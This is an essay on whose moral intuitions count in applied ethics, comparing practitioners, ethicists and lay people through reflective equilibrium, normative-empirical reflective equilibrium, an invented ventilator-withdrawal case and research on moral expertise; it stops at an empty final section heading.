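# Should the moral intuitions of lay people count alongside those of experienced practitioners?

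## What does it mean for a moral intuition to count?

Applied ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that deals with practical questions, such as when to stop a treatment, who should get a scarce organ, and what a driverless car should do when it cannot avoid hitting someone. Ethicists who work on these questions reason from general principles and also rely on moral intuitions, which are judgements about particular cases that seem right without being inferred from a stated principle. Intuitions differ from person to person, so ethicists have to decide whose to use. Some give special standing to the intuitions of practitioners, people with long experience of the work in question. Van Thiel and van Delden based their method, normative-empirical reflective equilibrium (NE-RE), on that idea. Other ethicists use the public's intuitions, as Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane do in their policy procedure,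 Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP).

In an invented case from intensive care, a man of seventy has spent three weeks on a ventilator and the staff no longer expect him to recover. If his doctor had known on the first day what she knows now, she would have decided against the ventilator without much hesitation, but switching it off today seems worse to her. An ethicist at the hospital tells her that the two acts are morally equivalent, since the illness, the prognosis and the outcome are the same. The man's daughter thinks that stopping now would break the team's promise to see the treatment through. Her father dreaded the machine and agreed to it only after they made that promise.

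Doctors and ethicists disagree about whether withdrawing a treatment is ethically different from withholding it, and about whether a doctor's feeling that it is counts as evidence or bias. Wilkinson and Savulescu, in *A Costly Separation Between Withdrawing and Withholding Treatment in Intensive Care*, state the ethicist's position as the equivalence thesis: if it is ethical to withhold a treatment, it would be ethical to withdraw it. They report that ethical analyses, professional guidelines and legal decisions support the thesis. The American Medical Association's *Withholding or Withdrawing Life-Sustaining Treatment* allows that there may be an emotional difference but denies that there is an ethical one. In a later article, Wilkinson and Savulescu acknowledge that some ethicists and health professionals disagree. They describe four kinds of circumstance in which the equivalence might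 fail, and propose ways to reduce bias in such decisions. Lars Ursin, an ethicist at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, by contrast treats the doctor's feeling as evidence. Michael Cook, editor of the bioethics site BioEdge, quotes him as wanting the guidelines rewritten and as objecting to the idea that professionals and patients should be "educated" out of judgements he thinks sound.

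### Intuitions and considered judgements

Psychologists and philosophers use the word "intuition" a little differently. Musschenga (2010), in *The epistemic value of intuitive moral judgements*, explains that for the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, a moral intuition appears suddenly in consciousness, with a feeling of approval or disapproval and no awareness of any steps of reasoning. Speed matters less for ethics. The doctor may have thought about the ventilator for a week, but her judgement is still an intuition if she did not derive it from a rule. Musschenga describes an intuition as a "seeming", something that presents itself as true, and it can go on seeming true after a person stops believing it. The doctor might fully accept the ethicist's argument and find that switching off still seems worse.

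A considered judgement is one that a person makes with knowledge of the facts, time to think, and no evident bias or self-interest. DeGrazia and Millum, in *Methodology*, a chapter on how to do bioethics, list haste, anger, a vested interest, and a close relationship with one of the parties among the things that disqualify a judgement. Applied strictly, this list rules out the daughter's judgement. The doctor's is almost as suspect, because she has to turn the switch and answer for it afterwards. The ethicist's passes most easily, partly because she has so little at stake. But setting aside a person's judgement on these grounds does not disqualify her from judging other cases. A year later, the daughter could judge another family's case with everything she learned at her father's bedside and without a stake in the outcome.

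### Working through the ventilator case

Reflective equilibrium is a method of justification in which people adjust their judgements about cases and their general principles until they cohere. The philosopher John Rawls gave it its standard form. *Reflective Equilibrium*, Knight's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls it the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

Suppose the doctor tries it. She starts with what she already believes, which is that stopping the ventilator is worse than never starting it, that doctors should not continue treatment that no longer helps the patient, and that giving this man a lethal injection would be wrong, even if letting him die might not be. DeGrazia and Millum point out that people often learn they hold a belief like the last one only when someone puts the two cases side by side. Next she discards the beliefs she has reason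 to distrust, such as one she formed at four in the morning after an argument with a surgeon.

Then she looks for a principle that would yield as many of the remaining judgements as possible. "It is worse to take away what keeps a patient alive than never to provide it" does fairly well. The ethicist then asks her to imagine a ventilator that stops by itself every midnight until a nurse restarts it. If nobody restarts it, the team has only failed to provide the next day's treatment, which the doctor's principle counts as less wrong than taking treatment away. But she also believes that a timer cannot make that kind of moral difference.

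DeGrazia and Millum describe three ways to resolve the conflict: reject the principle, reject the verdict that conflicts with it, or show that the two were never inconsistent. The doctor could drop her original intuition and attribute it to how it feels to turn a switch. She could keep it and accept that the timer matters after all. Or she could take up what the daughter said. Perhaps switching off seemed worse because of the promise, and there is usually no promise to continue a treatment that nobody has started. On that reading, withholding and withdrawing treatment are equivalent unless the staff have promised to continue.

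DeGrazia and Millum would ask whether such an amendment is ad hoc. An exception for ventilators on this ward would be ad hoc, because it removes the awkward case and changes nothing else. The exception for promises also covers dialysis and feeding tubes, so the doctor can check whether its results are believable in those cases. The daughter has raised a consideration that the other two had not, though whether it is a good one remains open.

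If the doctor stops once her principles fit her initial judgements, with only minor revisions, she has reached a narrow reflective equilibrium. In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) says this describes a person's sense of justice more or less as it is. He thought moral philosophy should aim for the wide form, in which a person considers all the principles to which she might plausibly conform her judgements, along with the philosophical arguments for them, and may change her view radically. The doctor would have to study theories of acts and omissions, the psychology of blame, and how future patients would be affected if doctors hesitated to start treatments they felt unable to stop. Rawls doubted that anyone could complete the task. Norman Daniels, who developed the wide form, added that, to avoid circularity, the background theories need some support independent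 of a person's initial judgements. If the doctor believes a theory that withdrawal is killing only because withdrawal feels worse, the theory gives that feeling no extra support.

Whose judgements go in matters more in the narrow form than in the wide one. A doctor and an ethicist who both stopped at the narrow stage would each end up with a neater version of the opinion they started with, so choosing the person would nearly amount to choosing the answer. The wide form weakens that connection but doesn't remove it, and Rawls allowed that people's initial judgements may affect where they end. Knight also quotes T. M. Scanlon, another defender of the method, who holds that it is incompatible with singling out any class of judgements as justified in advance, and with leaving out any class of considered judgements. Scanlon was writing about kinds of judgement rather than kinds of people. Still,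 anyone who wants to give doctors' intuitions extra weight from the start, or to exclude the daughter's, seems to need an argument that the method itself does not provide.

### Rawls's competent judge

Rawls had faced the question of whose judgements to use twenty years before *A Theory of Justice*. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951) he proposed to find moral principles by working out which ones would reproduce the considered judgements of "competent moral judges", and he set four conditions for being one:

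- normal intelligence, and no more than that;
- knowledge of ordinary facts about the world and of the particular facts of the case;
- reasonableness, by which he meant following evidence, looking for reasons on both sides, being willing to reconsider, and knowing one's own prejudices well enough to allow for them;
- sympathetic knowledge of the interests in conflict, from having lived them or from imagining what they mean to the people who have them, and giving each the care one would give one's own.

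Rawls deliberately left occupation off his list of qualities, because he regarded it as a mark of ideology to claim a monopoly of moral truth for some race, social class or "institutional group". He wanted qualities that people everywhere can have, at least to some degree.

Experience is still relevant. An intensive-care doctor will usually know the facts of a ventilator case better than anyone else involved, so she may meet the second condition more fully. The fourth condition favours her less. Rawls held that a person meets it better the more interests she can appreciate from direct experience, and the interests at stake here include those of people who are helpless, in pain or watching a parent die. Former patients and relatives have been in those positions themselves. A practitioner has seen them many times while treating patients, and Rawls does not say in the text which kind of experience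 is worth more.

Rawls also set tests for the judgements themselves, some of which would exclude lay and expert judgements alike. The judge must have nothing to gain or lose by the decision. The judge must also not reach the verdict by consciously applying an ethical principle, because verdicts produced by applying a principle cannot support it. So if the ethicist calls the two acts equivalent because she accepts the equivalence thesis, her verdict is no evidence for the thesis. Rawls excluded all judgements on hypothetical cases, which would rule out judgements about the midnight timer and most survey vignettes. He also required stability, so if competent judges disagree about similar cases, none of their verdicts qualifies. By that standard, no verdict on the ventilator question would count as evidence, and ethicists would have to settle the question with principles drawn from easier cases.

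In 1951, Rawls wanted many judges, partly because their individual quirks would tend to cancel out. In *A Theory of Justice*, by contrast, "the views of the reader and the author are the only ones that count", and other people's opinions serve only to clear one's head. Baderin (2017), who traces these shifts in *Reflective equilibrium*, notes that a few years later Rawls again described the moral theorist as an observer of other people's moral conceptions. In his late political writings, he hoped that citizens with quite different outlooks would each reach the same conception of justice through their own reflection.

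*Rawls' Methodological Blueprint* (2015) disputes that Rawls really changed course. It argues that he always tied justification to wide agreement, and that his remark about author and reader is misleading when taken alone. That may well be right about his aim, but it does not settle where the evidence should come from. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls assumed that reflective people's principles would be roughly the same, or would divide along a few familiar lines, and did not investigate whether they did. Baderin asks separately who supplies the judgements about cases, who supplies the principles, and who reconciles them. A nurse's or a citizen's intuitions can count as judgements about cases even if an ethicist supplies the principles and reconciles the two.

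### Evidence and entitlement

The people in the dispute fall into three groups. Practitioners have long experience of the practice in question, here intensive care. Ethicists have training in moral philosophy or bioethics, whether or not they have worked on a ward. Lay people have neither that experience nor that training. They include patients and relatives, who have experience of their own that most lay people lack. The groups can overlap, since a nurse may have a mother on a ventilator. Each group includes some people who are morally serious, meaning that they try to judge impartially, learn the facts and are willing to revise their views, and some who are not.

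Hospitals sometimes give lay people a formal say alongside physicians and ethicists. The Hastings Center's *Involuntary Withdrawal* describes a patient, RD, whose clinicians disagreed with his wish to stay on ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body. Hospital policy let staff withdraw life-sustaining treatment unilaterally only if a committee of ethicists, physicians and community members endorsed the decision.

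A hospital committee might include community members for two kinds of reason. They may notice things the professionals miss, which would make the committee more likely to get the decision right. This is an epistemic reason, because it counts their judgements as evidence of what is right. The other is a legitimacy reason: the hospital serves the community, so community members are entitled to a voice in how it treats people. If a member's judgement turned out to be unreliable, the epistemic reason for counting it would no longer apply, but the legitimacy reason still would, much as voters keep the vote after choosing badly.

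The daughter's view may count both as evidence and because she has a right to take part in the decision. The AMA wants physicians to include the patient's surrogate (the person who speaks for a patient who cannot) in discussing his goals and preferences. If the daughter is his surrogate, she is included because she is likely to know what he wanted and because she speaks for him. A retired intensive-care nurse in another city has no right to take part, but her view of the ventilator question might be excellent evidence. Disputes about lay and expert opinion don't get resolved when one party is talking about reliability and the other about rights.

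The two aims can also conflict in practice. Baderin, who treats reflective equilibrium as an epistemic tool and sets its democratic uses aside, observes that legitimate political decisions often depend on keeping deep disagreements hidden, and that the search for equilibrium exposes these disagreements. For example, a hospital might find it easiest to get everyone to accept a rule on ventilators if it doesn't ask for their reasons.

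### Can a survey show what ought to be done?

Some philosophers object to collecting intuitions at all, because a survey establishes what people think, and no statement about what ought to be done follows from that alone. Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues (2018) address this objection in *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*. They had people choose whom to hit in a virtual-reality driving simulator and analysed the choices of 189 of them, but insisted that normative conclusions had to come from ethical theories. They cite the psychologist Joshua Greene, who grants that nobody can deduce an "ought" from scientific findings but argues that the findings can help support a moral conclusion when combined with a normative premise.

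For the ventilator, such an argument might run as follows:

1. Most experienced clinicians judge, on reflection, that stopping is worse than not starting.
2. The reflective judgement of experienced clinicians is some evidence of what is right in such cases.
3. Nothing about how they reached this judgement gives reason to discount it.
4. So there is some reason to think that stopping is worse.

The first line is a supposition that only empirical research could establish. Research also bears on the third line and can undermine it, for instance by showing that the judgement changes with the wording of the question. The second line is the normative premise, which no survey can establish. The argument is equally valid with "citizens" in place of "experienced clinicians", so the two schools disagree largely about which version of the second line is true. The conclusion is deliberately weak, since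 it gives the ethicist something to explain but leaves open that she may be able to explain it away.

A sceptic can ask why anyone's intuitions should be evidence at all. Richard Brandt, whom Knight quotes, complained that nobody had given a reason to think that the strength of a moral belief matches its credibility. Knight replies that this complaint applies more strongly to the narrow form than to the wide one, because a view that has survived comparison with rival principles and theories is typically more credible than one that has not. That seems true, but it only ranks views against each other, and the best-tested view may still not be credible.

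There is also no agreed set of right answers to check moral intuitions against. Musschenga gives the example of a transplant team that has agreed to give a heart to the patient in greatest need. Researchers could compare that team's quick verdicts with careful scoring. But people do not agree on the criteria for questions such as the genetic modification of animals, so nobody can establish afterwards whether the intuitive answer was better or worse than the reasoned one. The ventilator question looks more like the animal case. Researchers cannot mark the doctor, the ethicist and the daughter right or wrong, but they can look for signs of unreliability, such as a verdict that shifts with the order in which someone hears the cases. They can also ask whether the people who hold a verdict know what might be distorting their view and would reconsider if shown that it was.

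## How is practitioners' moral experience built into ethical reasoning?

The doctor in the ventilator case supplied the intuitions and did all the reasoning herself, whereas in normative-empirical reflective equilibrium (NE-RE) an ethicist does the reasoning and draws many of the intuitions from doctors, nurses and others in the practice.

### The return to practice

Doctors were once the only people who discussed medical ethics, and they mostly discussed the norms of their own profession. Van Delden (1999) recounts in *De herontdekking van de praktijk* ("The rediscovery of practice") that this changed in the late 1960s, when outside ethicists and the public joined in. He suggests that people may have become more sceptical of science and wanted some influence over what professionals did. Medical ethics gradually became part of general moral philosophy. Skill in ethical argument came to matter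 more than knowledge of medicine, and ethicists gave little moral weight to context, practical wisdom or clinical experience.

Interest in what happens on the wards was already returning in the 1980s. By one limited count, empirical work grew from 1.5 per cent of the bioethics literature in 1980 to more than 5 per cent in 1989. In the Netherlands, the medical sciences board of the research funder NWO later required projects in its ethics and health programme to have an empirical component. Van Delden doubted that every project needed to generate new data, but he noticed that the requirement had led Dutch ethicists to argue about method, since it is hard to draw a moral conclusion from interview results.

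Some advocates of this "empirical ethics" made large claims for it. Musschenga (2009), in *Empirical ethics and the special status of the practitioner's judgements*, quotes an editorial by Borry, Schotsmans and Dierickx, who wrote that ethics should start from the study of people's actual beliefs, intuitions, behaviour and reasoning. Musschenga agrees that such study is informative, but not that ethics has to start there. *How Experience Confronts Ethics* (2009) calls for a sharp break with analytic moral philosophy, which it says uses facts only to apply norms and never to challenge them. A philosopher working this way might read a survey of intensive-care nurses to learn how hard the equivalence thesis will be to put into practice, without considering whether the nurses have found something wrong with it.

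Van Delden wanted something less drastic. His colleague Guy Widdershoven thought ethicists should interpret what moves people in a practice, discuss that interpretation with them, and learn along with them. Two other colleagues, Musschenga and Wim van der Steen, also valued information about practice, but van Delden suspected that they wanted it mainly to make arguments built from theory fit the facts. He thought Widdershoven left too little room for criticising a practice, and that Musschenga and van der Steen treated what practitioners said as something to reason about rather than as part of the reasoning. He proposed a middle way, but admitted that a proposition attached to his own doctoral thesis had warned readers to distrust anyone who calls two views extreme and presents his own as the middle way.

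He agreed with Musschenga and van der Steen that ethicists should not simply defer to practitioners, because a practice's routines do not always match its ideals.

### What goes into the equilibrium

Van Delden chose reflective equilibrium because none of its elements has a special epistemic status. He took most of the elements from the "network model", which the ethicists Van Willigenburg and Heeger designed to find good reasons for action in particular cases. Van Delden wanted a theory for a whole area of practice, such as decisions not to resuscitate, so he added background theories.

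| Version | Starting judgements | Other elements | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rawls's and Daniels's wide reflective equilibrium | The thinker's considered judgements | Principles, background theories | Justifying ethical theories |
| Van Willigenburg and Heeger's network model | Intuitions | Principles, morally relevant facts | Finding reasons for action in a particular case |
| Van Delden's proposal | Intuitions of many people, such as practitioners | Principles, morally relevant facts, descriptive and normative background theories | Building a theory for one area of practice |

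An ethicist who worked on resuscitation in this way would need two kinds of empirical material. One is facts, such as how often resuscitation succeeds in very frail patients and what condition the survivors are in. The other is what practitioners think is right, for example whether nurses think a doctor may decide against resuscitation without telling the patient. Her normative background theories could include an ideal of how doctors and patients should treat each other.

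Van Thiel (2009) set out the method as NE-RE in *Moral wisdom in the balance*, her doctoral thesis, which van Delden supervised. She argues that ethicists can get concepts and arguments from philosophers and from debate with colleagues, but generally lack in-depth knowledge of the moral side of problems in places like hospitals. She uses "moral wisdom" to mean a deeper understanding of the moral situations in a practice, and treats people's intuitions as reflections of their moral experience. Ordinary reflective equilibrium, as she understands it, has room only for the intuitions of "the thinker", the person who does the reasoning. In NE-RE, the thinker also includes other people's intuitions and uses empirical research to find out what they are.

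The research matters because an ethicist could otherwise rely on what a few nurses have told her over the years, and nurses who like talking to ethicists may not share the views of other nurses.

Van Delden expected that collecting many people's judgements would make an ethicist less likely to only justify the opinions she began with, and would let her take disagreement into account. Van Delden also thought it gave the judgements more initial credibility. This added credibility depends on people making different mistakes. If forty nurses all recoil from switching off a ventilator because the patient dies in front of them, asking another forty will only make the ethicist more confident in the same error.

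It is less clear whose intuitions belong in NE-RE. Van Thiel and van Delden (2009), in *The justificatory power of moral experience*, attribute moral wisdom to people who "work and live" in a practice. Musschenga takes them to be interested in the intuitions of health professionals. But a man on dialysis three days a week arguably lives in a practice too, as does a mother who has cared for a disabled child for ten years. Van Delden mentioned practitioners only as an example of the people whose judgements an ethicist might collect, and the structure of NE-RE allows an ethicist to add the intuitions of patients, relatives or strangers. The case for preferring practitioners rests on the claim that they have moral wisdom, which Musschenga disputes.

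Practitioners also have no part in drawing the conclusion. In *A systematic review of empirical bioethics methodologies*, Davies, Ives and Dunn (2015) found 32 different methods for reaching moral conclusions using data on people's values, beliefs and experiences. They divide most of these into "dialogical" methods, in which researchers and participants reach a conclusion together, and "consultative" methods, in which researchers ask people for their views and a thinker then works out the conclusion without them. They class the methods based on reflective equilibrium as consultative. They also note that another equally careful thinker could reach a different conclusion.

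This arrangement makes sense if practitioners are included for what they know. If they were entitled to a say in the decision, interviewing them and then letting someone else decide would hardly be enough.

### How an intuition gains or loses force

Critics of reflective equilibrium have long objected that intuitions are not credible enough to guide moral reasoning. Ethicists often respond by sorting good intuitions from bad ones before the reasoning starts, much as Rawls did with his tests for competent judges. Van Thiel and van Delden call this the "credible input-justified outcome" strategy, and they think it fails. Their example is the work of the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who appeal to a common morality, a set of norms that all morally serious people are supposed to share.

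They propose a "good reasoning-justified outcome" strategy instead. Intuitions, principles and theories start with different amounts of justificatory power, the power to support a conclusion. Each can gain or lose power as the thinker tests it. The testing must meet several criteria, and the conclusion is justified if the reasoning was good. *Intuitions in Moral Reasoning* (2014), a chapter on NE-RE, describes the aim as being able to justify a moral view to people who have reached a different one.

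Davies and colleagues write that methods based on wide reflective equilibrium give all the elements equal weight. That does not quite fit van Thiel and van Delden's method, which lets some elements start with more weight than others, although even those can be revised.

The ventilator question shows how such a test might go. According to *Withdrawal Aversion and the Equivalence Test*, surveys indicate that health professionals share the doctor's strong sense that withdrawing treatment is more serious than withholding it. Suppose an ethicist gives this intuition some initial weight because so many experienced people share it. She then interviews clinicians and finds that most are thinking of patients whose families expected treatment to continue. She should then give the intuition more weight in cases where staff had promised to continue treatment, and less in others. If clinicians feel the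 same reluctance when nobody has promised anything, she might turn to psychology. A good account of why people feel more responsible for what they do than for what they allow would explain the reluctance without justifying it. But if the intuition survives every check she can think of, she should start to doubt the equivalence thesis.

*Withdrawal Aversion and the Equivalence Test* also gives a reason to be wary of widely shared intuitions. In a large British survey in 1983, half the public said that sex between two adults of the same sex was always wrong. Three decades later, 22 per cent did. The article presumes, without specific evidence, that many health professionals had shared the earlier view. If so, an ethicist who interviewed British doctors in 1983 would have found a common, confidently held intuition that was badly wrong. She might have discovered that it had little support by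 asking whom such relationships harmed. But if she had shared the prejudice and chosen principles and theories that reflected it, her reasoning would not have exposed the error, because reasoning can expose a bad intuition only if something else in the system conflicts with it.

Van Thiel and van Delden also seem to rely on credible input more than they admit. They decline to certify intuitions in advance, but turning to people inside a practice because they usually have moral wisdom is already a judgement about the quality of the input. They could reply that moral wisdom only raises an intuition's initial credibility, which testing can lower again. That seems right, but it weakens the case for asking only practitioners. If the testing works, a lay person's poor intuition does little harm, and a good one may draw attention to something the practitioners missed.

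### The case of Ashley X

Van Thiel thought that NE-RE should be judged by the quality of the theories it produces and by how convincing the resulting practical views are. She ended her thesis by applying it to the real case of Ashley, a severely disabled girl whose doctors treated her to stop her growth. The case is also the subject of a later book chapter, *Reflective equilibrium as a normative empirical model* (2016).

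The case is a good test because the people who know most about the daily care of such children seldom write about bodily integrity. In a hypothetical version of the inquiry, an ethicist interviews paediatric nurses and parents of children with similar disabilities. Several nurses think it wrong to alter a healthy body for carers' convenience. Several parents think it right to keep a child small enough to lift, so that she can go on outings and keep living at home. The ethicist adds two principles to these intuitions, that doctors should act in a child's best interests and that they should not alter a healthy body without medical need. She also gathers facts about the risks of the treatment and about what hoists and paid help can do, and reads theories of disability and dignity.

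She then tests the intuitions against the other considerations. The nurses' objection loses some force if being carried and taken out is good for the child, because then the treatment benefits the child as well as the carers. The parents' view loses force if a hoist and a few more hours of help would achieve the same thing. There is also some reason to relax the principle about healthy bodies, but before making an exception for this treatment, the ethicist has to consider what else the exception would allow. If it also allowed doctors to sterilise disabled women to make their care easier, she would have a strong reason to keep the principle strict. She might conclude that stopping growth is permissible only when it clearly serves the child and no milder help would do. Another ethicist with the same interviews might give more weight to bodily integrity and forbid the treatment altogether.

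Van Thiel's second standard, how convincing the result is, doesn't specify who has to be convinced. If other ethicists are the judges, people who by her own account lack close knowledge of the practice will decide whether the method has captured it. Practitioners have that knowledge, but they may be most convinced by conclusions that match the intuitions they already hold. A conclusion that changed the minds of some people in both groups would be a better sign of success.

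### Third-person moral experiences

De Vries and Van Leeuwen (2010), in *Reflective Equilibrium and Empirical Data*, discuss a network model that uses the moral experiences of people in a practice as data. They call these experiences "third person" because they belong to people other than the thinker. The model, like Van Willigenburg and Heeger's, is meant for concrete situations. De Vries and Van Leeuwen believe there is a good defence for including such experiences, but they ask what exactly a moral experience is and how to determine which ones are relevant.

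Suppose a nurse tells an interviewer that after a patient's ventilator was switched off, she went home feeling she had abandoned him. She has described an experience without saying that anyone acted wrongly. An ethicist who records it as a judgement against withdrawing ventilation has added her own interpretation. If the nurse felt that way because her shift ended an hour before the patient died, her experience is relevant to staffing but has little bearing on withdrawal.

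The nurse's feeling may be a poor sign that the team did something wrong, even if few people would doubt that she felt it. To judge its credibility, the ethicist could ask whether the nurse knew what the patient had wanted, whether colleagues who were present saw the case the same way, and whether the nurse still sees it that way months later. The ethicist could do this before the reasoning starts and discard the experiences that fail, which would be a version of the credible-input strategy. Or she could let the experience in and test it along with everything else, as van Thiel and van Delden would prefer. The second approach has a practical advantage, because readers can dispute her reasons for rejecting an experience if she gives them in the argument, but may never hear about one she discarded beforehand.

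### What researchers say they do

Wangmo, Provoost and Mihailov (2023), in *The Vagueness of Integrating the Empirical and the Normative*, interviewed 26 researchers about how they get from data to moral conclusions. They recruited most of the researchers by searching for publications on empirical ethics and inviting the first authors. Several interviewees described a "back-and-forth" between concepts and data, which they linked to reflective equilibrium. One said that if people on the front lines systematically judged a case differently from the interviewee's own theory, either the theory needed updating or there had to be an account of why those people were wrong.

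Others were much vaguer. One described trying to mix and weigh norms, values and principles to "come to an equilibrium", but admitted that this method doesn't make clear the "big leap" to what people ought to do. Another compared the process to an opaque AI that takes in data and outputs conclusions, and expected that some justification would always tend to come after the fact. The researchers rarely mentioned coherence between intuitions and principles, or being willing to change principles in light of what they found. The interviews also didn't show that they were fully aware of having to give intuitions normative weight and screen them for bias.

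Some interviewees preferred to leave integration to collaboration between philosophers and social scientists, and named no particular method. Others said the empirical and the normative were inseparable from the start of a project. Wangmo and colleagues thought a few of this second group were mistaken about their own work, which looked either purely theoretical or purely descriptive.

The sample was small and unrepresentative, and only one participant was a theoretical ethicist. The interviews lasted about an hour, and the interviewers did not ask participants to go through their published papers or systematically confront them with other approaches. The study shows that many of these researchers could not readily say how they had reasoned, but it does not show that they reasoned badly, because people can often do things they cannot explain in an hour.

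That is a serious problem for NE-RE, because van Thiel and van Delden hold that a conclusion is justified by the reasoning behind it, not by the credibility of the inputs. A researcher who cannot describe her reasoning therefore cannot show that her conclusion is justified, and pointing to the people she interviewed is not even a partial defense. Readers also cannot tell whether the practitioners' intuitions affected her conclusion. She may have used the ones that agreed with her and explained away the others.

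Wangmo and colleagues think that a clear-cut method is probably neither possible nor welcome, and that some indeterminacy leaves room for creativity. But they warn that indeterminacy also leaves room for motivated reasoning, and they want researchers to be open about the theory behind their methods. A group of European scholars had already agreed on standards under which researchers should say how they chose their theoretical position, justify how they integrate data and theory, and report how they did so.

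*Justification of principles for healthcare priority setting* shows that researchers can make explicit how they move back and forth between moral judgements and principles. Empirical studies supply judgements about particular cases, and the researcher formulates principles that would account for them. She then checks whether the assumptions behind those judgements still hold where she wants to apply the principles. For example, people might reasonably hold patients responsible for their health when the patients are competent, well informed and involved in decisions about their care. A principle drawn from those judgements would not suit priority setting for the care of young children, who cannot be responsible in that way. The researcher still has to use her own judgement, but readers can see where she used it and disagree.

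An ethicist using NE-RE could keep a similar record of which intuitions she collected, which she rejected and what made her change a principle. A nurse whose intuition she had rejected could then read why and tell her if she had misunderstood it.

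## Does working in a practice make moral judgement better?

Written out as premises, van Thiel and van Delden's argument from moral wisdom runs roughly as follows:

1. People who work in a practice gain experience of the moral situations that arise in it.
2. That experience usually gives them moral wisdom.
3. Moral wisdom makes a person's intuitions about the practice more reliable.
4. So practitioners' intuitions about the practice deserve more weight than other people's.

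The conclusion compares practitioners with other people, but the premises are only about practitioners. If the ventilator patient's daughter learned as much in three weeks at his bedside as a nurse learns in a year, all three premises could be true and the nurse's intuition would still deserve no more weight than the daughter's. A defender of the argument also has to show that lay people lack what practitioners have, or have less of it.

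Hardly anyone would deny that moral wisdom makes intuitions more reliable, since that is roughly what "wisdom" means. People disagree about what kind of experience nurses and doctors get, and whether it makes them wise.

### Two meanings of experience

In *What (if anything) is Moral Experience?* (2025), the philosopher Sarah McGrath distinguishes two meanings of "experience". The first, which she calls résumé experience, is the kind a nurse lists on a job application. Employers care about it because people who practise an activity tend to get better at it. The second, which she calls impressions, includes tasting a wine or seeing that a tomato is red. Impressions support beliefs directly, whether or not they make anyone an expert. McGrath notes that writers on nursing ethics seem to mean résumé experience when they speak of moral experience.

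It isn't obvious what a person would have to practise to become better at morality. Aristotle's answer was acting virtuously. McGrath considers writing an ethics advice column and teaching moral philosophy, and suspects that they mostly make people good at those jobs. By the same reasoning, twelve years in intensive care give a nurse practice at intensive care. Whether they also give her practice at acting well depends on how staff on her ward act. If they routinely hurry families into decisions, she may become better at doing the same.

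Another philosopher, Eric Wiland, holds that people gain moral expertise by encountering good and bad things, such as pleasure and suffering, because they learn how much each one matters. McGrath objects that this would make breaking a toe or drinking a fine wine a moral experience. If Wiland is right, patients have at least as strong a claim to moral expertise as practitioners.

McGrath proposes that moral experience is perception with help from feeling. For example, a woman sees a frustrated parent hit a child in a car park and immediately judges it cruel. Her sense that something is wrong draws her attention to the scene and helps her get from what she sees to a moral judgement. McGrath also points out that philosophers who talk about "judgements about cases" usually mean types of case, and tend to neglect what people learn from single events. Someone who witnesses one event may realise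 that a kind of behaviour she had always thought harmless is wrong.

Moral experience may be the best description of what a nurse has and an ethicist lacks. The ethicist thinks about "a patient with no prospect of recovery", while the nurse remembers particular patients and what happened to them. But relatives who were there can have this experience too. McGrath also accepts that an experience could systematically mislead people and still be moral experience, just as someone who saw the wrong colours would still be seeing colours. So whether a nurse should trust her sense that something is wrong depends on how she came to have it.

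### Moral judgement as a skill

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart described how people acquire skills, and applied the description to ethics. In their account, a beginner follows rules, needs them less with practice, and as an expert sees what to do without working it out.

A new nurse who has to tell a family that a patient is dying might go through the points from her training in order. An experienced nurse might notice that the son stopped listening after the first sentence, and wait. She may not be able to cite a rule for waiting, but according to the Dreyfuses she doesn't need one, because principles are mainly aids for learners. When a familiar kind of case gives her trouble, she considers whether her intuitions fit it. She goes back to abstract principles only when a situation is so new that she has no intuition about it.

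On this account, it makes sense for an ethicist to collect practitioners' intuitions rather than their theories. But the Dreyfuses also think that everyone who has had a normal moral education is a moral expert. Most adults have practised keeping promises and telling the truth since childhood. Musschenga concludes that practitioners would have to do better than these ordinary experts, not just novices, at some specialised task in medical ethics.

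Musschenga doubts that moral skills develop by themselves as people get better at the technical side of their work. Using a scheme by the psychologists Darcia Narvaez and Daniel Lapsley, he distinguishes sensitivity, which includes reading a situation and taking another person's perspective, from skill in ethical judgement. A surgeon can become very good at operating without improving at either. Musschenga grants that some professionals work on their moral skills out of concern for their patients, and that others take courses, but in those cases they improve because of the effort and not the job alone. He thinks only some health professionals are moral exemplars in medical ethics, and that an ethicist looking for moral wisdom should collect the intuitions of those exemplars rather than everyone's.

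Van Thiel and van Delden claim only that practitioners *usually* have moral wisdom, so a few tactless surgeons don't refute them. But they would need evidence of how common moral wisdom is among practitioners, and years of practice don't show that. Musschenga has no figures either. His objection shows that experience isn't enough to make someone wise, but experience could still help most people a little.

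### Learning without a test result

Psychologists know more about when practice improves other kinds of intuition. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgement goes wrong, while Gary Klein had studied experts who use it well. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed that a person's intuitions are likely to be good if her environment is regular enough to be predictable and she has had the opportunity to learn its regularities, which usually means getting feedback.

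They describe a study of nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect babies developing life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how. The researchers went through particular incidents with them and identified several cues, some of which were not yet in the medical or nursing literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The nurses' situation fits both conditions well, because infection changes babies in fairly regular ways and a nurse soon learns whether a baby she worried about was ill.

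Kahneman had a less encouraging experience in the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training. After an interview and some field tests, he felt that he knew the candidates and could predict how they would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt just as strongly that he knew each candidate. He called this the illusion of validity. Certainty is a poor guide to accuracy, so a doctor who is certain that it would be wrong to switch off a ventilator may also be mistaken.

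The regularity condition may not be a problem for moral intuitions. If breaking a promise is wrong in one case, it is probably wrong in a very similar one. Feedback is much harder to get. If a doctor switches off a patient's ventilator and he dies, she can't find out whether he would have recovered. If he survives because she kept it running, she still doesn't know whether it would have been wrong to stop. She does find out whether the family complained and whether her colleagues approved. After twenty years she will probably be good at predicting what the people around her will accept, but those people may be wrong.

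A defender of moral wisdom could reply that some of this feedback is moral evidence. If a mother says months later that the staff rushed her into agreeing to an operation, that is some reason to think that they did and that they wronged her. A nurse who has heard several such complaints might learn to recognise when a parent nods and asks no questions because she is frightened.

That seems true of wrongs that people can report afterwards, such as pressure, humiliation or untreated pain. It doesn't help much when the patient is dead, or when the question is whether withdrawing a treatment is worse than withholding it. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, the nurse's sense that a mother is being rushed deserves more trust than her sense that withdrawing is worse.

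### Goods that only insiders can see

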